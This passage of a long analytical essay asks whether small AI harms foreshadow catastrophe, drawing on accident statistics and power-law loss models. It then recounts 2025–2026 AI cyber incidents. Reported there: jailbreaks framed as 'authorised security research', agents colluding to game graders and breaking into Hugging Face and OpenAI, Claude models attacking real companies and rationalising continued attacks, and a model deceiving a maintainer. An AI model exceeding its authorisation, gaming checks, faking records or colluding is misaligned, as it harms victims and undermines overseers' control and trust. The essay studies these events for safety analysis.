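Five incidents of the same kind would bring the probability to 88% if they were independent, but they seldom are, because a few companies build most of the leading models, and reporters and testers look harder for other incidents after the first. Five reports from the same badly designed test should count as closer to one observation than to five.

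Comparisons between models are usually better evidence than single events. Some AI system was almost certain to do something harmful this year, whether harms will stay small or grow. If stronger models acted harmfully more often than weaker ones in the same test, that would be much harder to explain on the view that harms stay small.

### The accident pyramid

Safety managers have treated small accidents as evidence about large ones for almost a century. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published a ratio based on accidents at about 1,500 organisations. According to The Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*, he concluded that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. The numbers form a pyramid when drawn as a diagram, and many managers inferred that reducing the minor accidents at the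 base would also reduce the major injuries at the top.

That inference works only if small and large accidents have the same causes. The ratio doesn't show that they do, and nobody can check the ratio itself because Heinrich's data are lost.

Yorio and Moore, in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle* (2018), used data from more than 27,000 American mines to test whether a mine's accidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. Each additional permanently disabling injury multiplied the odds of a death by 6.6, and each additional near miss raised them by 8%. Much of this was an effect of size, since large mines have more accidents of every kind. After the researchers adjusted for hours worked and the other types of accident, each disabling injury multiplied the odds by 1.37 and each near miss raised them by 2%. Less serious injuries no longer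 predicted deaths.

Near misses still predicted deaths even though many actual injuries did not. This is probably because the only near misses mines had to report were ones that could easily have killed someone, such as roof falls, explosions and failures of hoisting equipment.

*Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, an article from the American Society of Safety Professionals, reports a similar divide in a study of seven multinational companies. Only 21% of reported cases could realistically have led to a death or serious injury. Failures in life-saving safety programmes caused 42% of the cases in that group and none of the others. The researchers had sorted the cases by how dangerous the situation was, so some difference in causes was bound to appear. But there is also a divide in national figures. Over 15 years, the American rate of non-fatal recordable injuries fell by 51%, while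 the rate of deaths fell by only about half as much.

Small and large accidents sometimes share a cause. In Dunlop's *Beyond the safety triangle*, the safety researcher Andrew Hale gives the example that an object falling from a crane may kill a person below, graze them or miss. But he doubts a chemical company will prevent a major disaster by getting its staff to "hold the handrail when walking down stairs".

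Some minor AI incidents could easily have been much worse, such as when an agent escapes from a test and happens to do little damage. Others seem to have little potential for greater harm, such as when Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy in 2022. A database that counts both kinds together will be a poor guide to catastrophe. Its total will also rise as more people use AI, just as larger mines have more accidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that incidents per unit of use seem to be falling, while the largest possible loss from a single incident seems to be rising.

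### Heavy tails

Insurers extrapolate from the sizes of losses. In many kinds of disaster, the chance that an event exceeds a size x follows a power law:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

Here m is the smallest event that counts and α describes how quickly larger events become rarer. The chance that an event is at least 1,000 times the minimum is one in a million at α = 2 and one in a thousand at α = 1. A distribution with a low α has a heavy tail, meaning that rare events are large enough to account for much of the total harm.

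Researchers can estimate α from small events, which are common, and then use the formula to calculate the frequency of events larger than any on record. The method assumes that large events follow the same law as small ones and that the law does not change over time.

*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) uses cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 to estimate how much rarer large events are than small ones. The researchers used a language model to find claims that arose from the same event, and identified more than 150 events with at least two victims. Four of these had cost about $1 billion or more. The claims did not show the full economic losses, so the researchers ranked events by number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims from each year. A power law with α = 0.74 fitted well, which means that an event with ten times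 as many victims is about 5.5 times rarer.

From this they estimated that an event as large as the biggest in their data, the 2023 theft of files through the transfer program MOVEit, should happen about every four years. An event 100 times larger, which they estimated would cost up to $200 billion, should happen about every 206 years. That second estimate is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 621 years. Two other curves fitted the data about as well, and both imply that extreme events are rarer.

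Other estimates of α for cyber losses differ enough to greatly change the estimated risk of large events. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, cite studies that put it between 0.6 and 0.7, about the same as for nuclear accidents. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also found values below 1 across business sectors. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) found a value of about 1.2 using cybercrime complaints, most of which concerned fraud.

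| Data | α | Chance that an event exceeds 1,000 times the minimum | Average size with no upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| For comparison | 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 times the minimum |
| Cybercrime complaints (*Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*) | about 1.2 | 1 in 4,000 | 6 times the minimum |
| Cyber events with several victims (Henderson and colleagues) | 0.74 | 1 in 166 | infinite |
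| Cyber losses (Chen and Wang) | 0.6 to 0.7 | 1 in 63 to 1 in 126 | infinite |

The average is infinite whenever α is 1 or less. At α = 1, events between 1 and 10 times the minimum size add as much to the average as events between 10 and 100 times the minimum, and so does every tenfold range above that. In practice, the average recorded loss keeps jumping upwards as larger events occur, so it can't be used to predict future losses.

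Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied the death tolls of 565 wars and other mass killings of the past 2,000 years. The tolls seemed to have an infinite average, which is impossible because no war can kill more people than are alive. They rescaled the tolls so that the world's population corresponded to infinity, fitted a heavy-tailed curve, and converted the result back. The true average came out finite but at least 1.5 times the average of the recorded wars, because the record is too short to include the worst that could happen.

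An upper bound on harm therefore cuts off the tail, but the average depends heavily on where the bound is. If no event can do more than H worth of damage, and any event that would have done more counts as H, the average is

m + m × [(H/m)^(1−α) − 1]/(1−α)

With α = 0.74, the average event is about 20 times the minimum if the bound is 1,000 times the minimum, and about 137 times the minimum if the bound is a million times. A record of 150 mostly small events would look much the same in both cases, so estimating the average requires finding the bound another way, for example by asking how many hospitals or banks depend on the same software.

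More capable AI could raise that bound and also change the rest of the curve. If AI made every cyber event ten times as damaging, the chance of exceeding any given large loss would rise 5.5-fold, and Henderson and colleagues' 206-year event would happen about every 37 years. Better defences could have the opposite effect. We can't tell which effect is stronger from Henderson and colleagues' claims data, because they end in 2024, before agents could carry out much of an attack.

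Insurers disagree about whether the worst cyber losses have already happened, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), although past losses suggest that they have priced catastrophic cyber risk fairly well. Heavy tails are a good reason not to treat the largest loss so far as the largest possible, but they are weak evidence about AI in particular, since the same argument applies to earthquakes.

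### A shared cause

The argument that depends most on how AI works is that small and large harms could come from the same disposition. Reward hacking is the usual example. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a program so that it passes a set of tests, and the agent alters the tests instead. In a weak system this is a nuisance that the developer soon notices. A much stronger system in charge of a company's finances might alter the records that managers use to judge it, without anyone noticing.

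Treating a small harm as evidence of a larger one assumes that the disposition behind it will survive as models improve, and that greater capability will make its effects worse. Many AI failures don't meet the second condition. For example, a chatbot that invents a refund policy lacks knowledge or care, and a better model should make that mistake less often. But an agent that cheats because training rewarded high scores may get better at cheating as its other abilities improve.

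Some evidence suggests that the disposition lasts. Yudkowsky and Soares list examples in *Will there be warning shots?*, another page that accompanies their book. Anthropic's Claude models cheated on coding problems, and OpenAI's o1 succeeded in a security challenge by hacking. Similar behaviour in models from different companies suggests that a shared training method causes it, but doesn't show how often a stronger model would cheat when much more was at stake.

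Developers can train models to cheat less, but a lower measured rate of cheating could mean either that the tendency has weakened or that the model has learned to cheat only where graders don't look. Testers could distinguish these cases by checking for a kind of cheating that the training never penalised.

Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI with the Apollo programme. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers who understood every part of the spacecraft worked out the probable causes, including damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line, and changed the design. They argue that when an AI model misbehaves, developers retrain it until the behaviour is rare without finding out what went wrong inside it. If so, the cause of the small harm may remain in the next model.

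In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the essayist Gwern Branwen compares feeble threats from an AI system to those of a small child. Adults laugh when a toddler threatens to kill them because they know nearly all toddlers grow into normal adults. Nobody has comparable experience of how an AI system's dispositions change as it becomes more capable. The comparison is a good reason not to dismiss a threat for being clumsy, though it gives no reason to expect the disposition to get worse.

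### Whether a superintelligence would give warning

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect small harms to build up gradually to large ones. They point out that an AI system a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. They write that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots", because a system able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. Any disaster that people survive would almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and they could easily draw the wrong lesson. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say that the world needed more capable AI to defend against pandemics.

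This argument is convincing for a system far above human level in everything, including judging its own chances, but less so for the systems that might come before it. Current models solve research problems in mathematics but miscount objects such as coffee mugs, so a future one could be capable enough to try something dangerous and still misjudge whether it would succeed. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a model whose successor might have different aims would have a reason to act early, even with poor odds. If AI research speeds up only moderately, these intermediate systems would be in use for longer, leaving more time for one of them to fail visibly.

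If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the absence of a failed takeover attempt is not evidence for or against danger, because people who believe superintelligence will be dangerous and people who believe it will be safe both expect no failed attempts. The case for danger then has to rest on what people can observe in weaker systems and on the argument that the same faults would carry over to superintelligence.

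### How people read near misses

Even when an event is good evidence, people may not agree that it is a warning. Branwen objects to the whole idea of a warning shot, arguing that it is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". His example is Sydney, the name Microsoft's Bing chatbot used for itself in early 2023, when it threatened some users. Some people saw a hostile system that was too weak to carry out its threats. Others, including the Microsoft executive in charge, saw a bug that was easy to patch. By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so a sceptic can always take the second view. Branwen concludes that people who say they will worry once they see a warning shot are promising to worry once something convinces them to.

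He is right about how people use the term, but they can agree on what happened without agreeing on what to call it. Testers can record what a model did, under what conditions and how often. Two people who disagree about the danger can then compare how likely each thought that result was.

Near misses often fail to alarm people. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley argue that managers judge a near miss as a success because the outcome was good, and so feel safer afterwards although the statistical risk hasn't changed. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur went on to take more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened tended to take more care.

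A run of harmless outcomes is some evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than it seems. If each near miss has a 10% chance of becoming a disaster, 20 in a row still have a 12% chance of ending harmlessly (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Branwen notes that some people cite the occasions when Cold War commanders almost launched nuclear weapons as proof of danger, while others cite them as proof that the safeguards worked.

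### False alarms

People also mistake small harms for warnings of large ones. In February 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. It resembled the virus that health officials blamed for the 1918 pandemic, and the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people within the year. The pandemic never came, and the government stopped the programme in December after some recipients developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis.

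AI has also had false alarms. In 2017 newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots because they had invented a secret language. The bots were learning to negotiate and had drifted into garbled English because their training didn't reward proper sentences, so the researchers changed the training. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2, fearing people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Later models could do much of what OpenAI had feared, so its warning may have been mainly premature.

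A warning that worked can be hard to tell from a false alarm. Henderson and colleagues point out that some Covid models greatly over-predicted infections because they left out people's tendency to become more careful as deaths rose. They describe a similar reaction to NotPetya, a destructive program that spread between companies in 2017. Companies that NotPetya had not reached switched off their computers as the news spread. Such reactions may keep catastrophes smaller than a power law predicts. They would help less against an attack that AI agents completed before anyone heard about it.

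When real warnings are rare, most alarms will be false even if the test is fairly good. Suppose one incident in 20 comes from a fault that would lead to catastrophe in a stronger system, and a test flags 90% of those incidents and 20% of the rest. Out of 1,000 incidents, the test would flag 45 real warnings and 190 others, so about four alarms in five would be false. Every alarm would still be worth investigating, because a catastrophe would do far more damage than an unnecessary investigation. But a developer that stopped all work after every alarm would need a more accurate test.

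### Tests set in advance

Deciding beforehand what will count as a warning is one way to avoid arguing about every incident afterwards. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) propose a method for doing this, named after the birds that warned coal miners of poisonous air. Their canaries are advances in AI capability, so they can appear before any harm does.

The method starts with an outcome to anticipate, such as AI as capable as an average adult. Experts list the milestones on the way to it, then draw a map with an arrow from each milestone to those it would make easier. A milestone is a canary if it has many outgoing arrows, because reaching it could make many others easier, or if every route to something important passes through it.

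Cremer and Whittlestone interviewed 25 experts about what machine learning still could not do, and picked out three canaries, or early warning signs. One was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and reuse or revise it as new information arrives. Another was reasoning about things that are not directly visible, such as intentions. The third was representing the separate parts of a situation and recombining them, which they thought would help with grammar, mathematics and forming concepts.

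They drew the map themselves, without a panel of experts, and call it far from definitive. The canaries are also too vague. No score defines when memory counts as flexible, so in 2026 one person could say that AI passed that milestone years ago and another that it still hasn't. The method would work better if each canary had a named test and a threshold.

The same approach could apply to small harms. Before releasing a model, a developer could publish a test for reward hacking, the rate it would treat as a warning, and what it would do if the model exceeded that rate. People who expect harms to grow and people who expect them to stay small could each estimate the chance of that result. The test would be worth running to settle their dispute only if their estimates were far apart, in which case one side would have to change its mind by an amount it had already accepted.

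Cremer and Whittlestone accept that some canaries will be false alarms. They would rather spend a little too much on monitoring than miss a major change, so they favour a low threshold. They also acknowledge that a good map of milestones could help developers reach them sooner.

The canary method assumes that some time will pass between a warning sign, or canary, and the outcome it warns of. If AI systems compress years of research into months, a government that waits for the canary before debating a response may still be debating when the outcome arrives.

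## What AI cyberattacks up to December 2026 show

Most of the incidents people now cite as warnings come from computer security. In some, criminals or spies used an AI system to break into networks. In others, AI agents taking a test attacked real companies without being told to.

### Why break-ins came first

AI has done other kinds of harm. Families have sued OpenAI over suicides they blame on its chatbot, for example, but a chatbot doesn't have to be especially capable to do that kind of harm. Among the harms that take skill, computer break-ins came first, largely because an attack on a network is entirely digital. An agent with an internet connection already has most of what it needs, whereas somebody making a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and a laboratory.

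An attacker can also tell at once whether an attempt has worked. Developers can therefore train models on security problems much as they train them on mathematics, by rewarding success. In the usual exercise, called capture the flag, the tester hides a secret string of characters (the flag) on a machine, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. A program can mark the exercise by checking the string.

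Attack and defence use the same skills. A programmer who wants to repair a flaw has to find it first, and often has to show that somebody could exploit it. Filters that block attackers can therefore block defenders too. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company, which hosts AI models and datasets, tried to use leading commercial models to analyse an attack on its systems. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on their own machines.

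Computer break-ins are easier to document than most harms because computers log activity and AI companies test their models for hacking skill. This closer scrutiny may partly explain why cyberattacks appear to be ahead of other AI harms.

### Attacks that people directed

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that somebody was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations. That November, in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had presented itself to Claude as a security firm running defensive tests. Claude then did 80 to 90% of the operation by itself, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers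 and government agencies. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that some of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic did not name the victims.

The 80 to 90% figure is Claude's share of the work, but people still made the main decisions. They chose the targets and stepped in at a few points in each attack, for example to approve the theft of data. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret.

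An attack on the Mexican government a few months later seems to have done more damage. Between December 2025 and January 2026, an attacker who has not been publicly identified used Claude to break into several agencies, including the federal tax authority. Gambit Security, an Israeli company that found records of the attacker's conversations with Claude, told Bloomberg that the attacker had stolen 150 gigabytes of data, some of it related to 195 million taxpayer records. Several agencies said they had found no breach. Claude at first objected that the requests looked malicious, but complied when the attacker described them as authorised security research.

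Gambit later counted 1,088 instructions from the attacker and 5,317 commands that Claude ran on the agencies' machines, about five per instruction. So a person steered this attack closely, but it still went much further than the attacker might have got alone.

By May 2026, Google was finding AI used in many kinds of cyberattack. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) reports that APT45, a North Korean military group, had used AI to check thousands of attack programs. Google also found a malicious program, PromptSpy, that sends the contents of an infected Android phone's screen to Google's own model, Gemini, and uses the model's output to select its next action.

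In these attacks, AI mostly sped up methods that human hackers already knew. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, could also find flaws that experts had missed for decades. Anthropic reported thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic's engineers typically gave the model a short instruction and left it to work alone. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview turned known flaws into working attacks 181 times, while an earlier Claude model had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

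The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had ever completed it. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so a well-run real one would have been harder to attack.

Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave it to selected companies and software projects so they could repair flaws first. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one release of Firefox. But when Anthropic announced the model, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unrepaired. The discoveries harmed nobody, but they showed that AI could find flaws faster than people could fix them, which is dangerous once attackers have a comparable model.

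### The attack on Hugging Face

No person directed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. The two relevant models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, and an unusually persistent internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a flag.

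OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. Each was supposed to work alone, with no general access to the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), done with the safety research group Redwood Research, reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a place where other agents would see its messages and asked them for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using this improvised message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

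*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents took less than four hours to find a way to cheat by producing the correct flag for any task. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so they could have submitted it and received full marks. But some agents had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also examine how they got the flag. They spent the following days trying to get past this nonexistent check.

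The agents searched Hugging Face for clues about the scorer. On 10 July one of them found working account credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. The next day the agents got past the company's restrictions, and hundreds more dropped other projects to join them, bringing the total to about 700. By 12 July they controlled machines in several of Hugging Face's internal clusters (groups of linked computers). Early that morning many agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, and METR could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

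Agents then attacked OpenAI's own network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they had gained full administrator access to a research cluster by 19 July, when a security alert led staff to investigate. The next day, OpenAI connected the activity with the Hugging Face break-in, and it said so publicly on 21 July. Agents had been leaving one another messages during training since May, and one OpenAI team had noticed some of the messages.

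Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. The agents had obtained some private data and credentials, including credentials for the company's internal messaging, and had copied private test data into a public dataset. None of this raised their score. Hugging Face found no changes to the models and datasets it offers the public, and OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected. Most of the known harm was the work of recovery, in which Hugging Face rebuilt machines, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and reported the attack to the police.

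### Why the agents did it

Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the attack. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700.

ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its programs can't be attacked through the specified flaw. OpenAI's share of unsolved tasks was lower than that, presumably because its scorer also accepted flags that agents had obtained in other ways. A model trained with such a scorer learns to pursue impossible tasks, because it may be able to get the reward another way.

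OpenAI says that the agents were mainly trying to cheat by looking up solutions, but METR found that they were more interested in the grader. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed an interest in how the grader worked and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Understanding the grader was the main motive for about 60, and finding solutions or records for about 30. Both are reward hacking, but a model that studies its grader is harder to correct than one that copies answers, because protecting the solutions better would not stop it.

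The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no agent that had concluded the opposite. Yet of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. A few refused. The group did keep some ethical limits, but they were inconsistent. It broke into dozens of servers but rejected a proposal to send a polite email to a dataset's owner because that might amount to manipulating a real person.

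Many agents also helped others even when this put them at a disadvantage. Some deliberately ended or crashed their own runs to provide information about the scorer. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents were supposed to cooperate. The message board also made individual agents less restrained. One agent paused because it thought running code on Hugging Face's system would be unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted a message giving permission.

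At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained a false record, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the false records that METR found were small, obvious trials meant to deceive the automated scorer. METR saw little sign that the agents wanted to deceive people, but the same trick could mislead a person who relied on the transcript.

METR's investigators had only six days at OpenAI and far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol. That model was behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. The investigators did not catch it lying but could not rule that out. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The main sequence of events is well supported,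 since the messages, the transcripts and Hugging Face's own logs are consistent with one another, but the counts of motives are rougher.

Experts disagreed about whether the models had gone "rogue". In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Surrey, said they had not, because they did what OpenAI asked and merely cheated. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, thought the word fitted behaviour so far from what the developer intended. METR's findings support Hobbhahn's view. Under ExploitGym's instructions, agents could use only the specified flaw, and they discussed that rule at length while trying to get round it. Woodward is right, though, that their motives can be traced to the test and to other agents taking it. METR's account contains no sign of a hidden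 plan from before the test.

In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot and perhaps the last. The attack is evidence against the view that such harms will stay small, because few people who held that view would have predicted that hundreds of agents would join an unauthorised attack. Whether it will be the last warning depends on how soon models become able to avoid detection. These agents left tens of thousands of messages behind, and earlier agents had overloaded one of OpenAI's internal services until it failed.

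### Attacks during other companies' tests

The news from OpenAI prompted Anthropic to search its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases from 2026 in which Claude attacked real organisations, and the company found a fourth in August. Each began as a capture-the-flag exercise. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but somebody had left the connection open by mistake, so Claude didn't have to break out of the test environment.

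In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.7 later attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real and carried on. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was unrelated to the exercise.

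The case that worries Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. Anthropic could reach only two of the victims in the first three cases when it began contacting them, and neither had noticed anything.

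In July, Anthropic considered these cases closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude kept describing its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When other copies of the model were shown the same evidence without the preceding history, they were much more likely to recognize that it came from a real system. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

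The research model's decision to stop was also less reassuring than it had seemed, because it kept attacking in most reruns. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it also accepted the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated.

These attacks were rare in Anthropic's tests. The company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found that Claude had attacked real organisations in six of them, or about one in 23,500. The rate must be higher among runs where Claude did have internet access. A later search of 481 million transcripts of many kinds found no other cases as serious. Anthropic found no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence, which makes its four cases milder than OpenAI's.

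Meta and Google had similar incidents. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed its case on 5 August. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and says that it changed the victim's internal systems. Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026) says that Google's Gemini models broke into three companies in May, reportedly without retrieving any information. Google confirmed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Google had until then been one of the few leading AI companies with no such lapse on record, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

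The same testing company, Irregular, was involved in all six cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google. Willison (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. The six cases are therefore much weaker evidence that the industry contains its models badly than six independent cases would be. They are better evidence about the models, which came from three developers and all attacked real systems when they could reach them, although the tests had told all of them to attack something.

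A UK government test provides a more useful comparison between models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security challenge in July 2026, with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

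In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive people. AISI had worded some tasks so that they wrongly appeared to have no legitimate solution, but the agent sometimes behaved this way even when it had the information it needed.

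If all seven models had been equally prone to such actions, the other five would have had only about a 2% chance of avoiding them in 44 runs. That calculation assumes the runs were independent, but they weren't, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI's account also doesn't show that the well-behaved models were the weaker ones, and Anthropic's own comparison suggests the opposite. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so nobody knows how they would behave in a real one. The tendency may depend more on how a developer trains a model than on how capable the model is.

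### Reasons for caution

Nearly all the undirected attacks happened in tests without the protections that ordinary customers' agents have. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. OpenAI's monitors were not running on the test, but they would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic found that filters on a released model would have blocked the first three of the company's incidents.

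Those findings suggest that an ordinary customer's agent is less likely to do the same thing, but they are less reassuring about criminals. A criminal who runs a downloadable model can remove its safeguards, and OpenAI expects such models to soon be as capable as its own. Companies also use their strongest models internally before releasing them to the public, sometimes with fewer restrictions. Agents also behaved unsafely outside that summer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers had defied their users' intentions, broken out of tests or faked results.

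Some widely feared attacks did not happen. In October 2026, security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people expected attackers with AI to exploit them before website owners could install the emergency fixes of 21 October. On 26 October, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass exploitation. In 2021, by contrast, attackers were exploiting a comparable flaw, Log4Shell, on a huge scale within days. The PHP case is modest evidence that defenders can keep up, but only five days had passed since the fixes, and some large organisations, including the BBC, had protected themselves by limiting access to their sites.

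In November technical failures affected Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and another failure stopped flights across the United States. Many people suspected AI. According to the Associated Press, the government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures. AI may have contributed indirectly, because organisations were hurrying to repair flaws that AI had found, and hasty repairs can break things. The US director of national intelligence blamed the National Security Agency's failure on such a repair.

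Robert Lee, who runs Dragos, a company that protects the control systems of power plants and factories, raised a different objection in the Financial Times in November 2026. He argued that talk of worst cases distracts from attacks already happening. He has a point about priorities. The thefts in Mexico probably affected more people than all the runaway tests combined, and a security team that spends its time preparing for a superintelligence may neglect an old server that any criminal could enter. But his argument is about what defenders should focus on now, and it gives no reason to think that the larger risks are small. Some defenses also help with both current attacks and larger risks. In AISI's test, a careful maintainer stopped the most serious attack by refusing to approve code from strangers, which is good practice against human attackers too.

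### Misuse, misalignment and weak oversight

The incidents warn of different things, and several warn of more than one.

| Incident | Who directed the attack | Known damage | What it warns of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | A Chinese state-sponsored group | Some of about 30 attempted break-ins succeeded | Misuse |
| Mexican agencies, 2025–26 | An unidentified attacker | 150 gigabytes stolen, according to Gambit | Misuse |
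| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Nobody | Some private data and many credentials taken | Misalignment and weak oversight |
| Anthropic's four cases, 2026 | Nobody chose real targets | Break-ins at several organisations; malicious code ran on 15 systems | Misalignment and weak oversight |
| Meta and Google, 2026 | Nobody chose real targets | Break-ins at four companies | Weak oversight; too little is public to judge the models |
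| AISI's test, July 2026 | Nobody | None known | Misalignment, including deception of real people |

The misuse cases are only partly relevant to biology. They show that states and criminals will try to use leading models for harm, and that they can sometimes talk a model out of refusing. A person trying to make a biological weapon might well use the same approach. But the cases don't show whether a model could guide that person through laboratory work, where a failed attempt wastes weeks and the mistake can't be found by running a program. The modest damage in these cases also doesn't show that biological harm would be modest, because a software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, but nobody can deliver a treatment for a new disease that quickly.

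The undirected attacks are closer to what people fear from a loss of control. Agents at OpenAI escaped their restrictions, organised themselves, gathered credentials that might be useful later and took over part of the company's network. All of these would help an AI system trying to escape human control for good. But OpenAI's account describes no attempt by the agents to copy themselves elsewhere or to stop anyone from shutting them down. When Hugging Face cancelled their credentials, some agents reported this on the message board and others waited for the service to come back.

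## When past warnings led to action

A warning prevents harm only if somebody acts on it, so the attacks of 2026 could be good evidence of a larger danger and still change nothing. Research on disasters and the histories of hazards such as asbestos and nuclear power show how governments have responded to earlier warnings. Both are imperfect guides to AI, partly because people remember ignored warnings better than the ones that worked.

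### Focusing events

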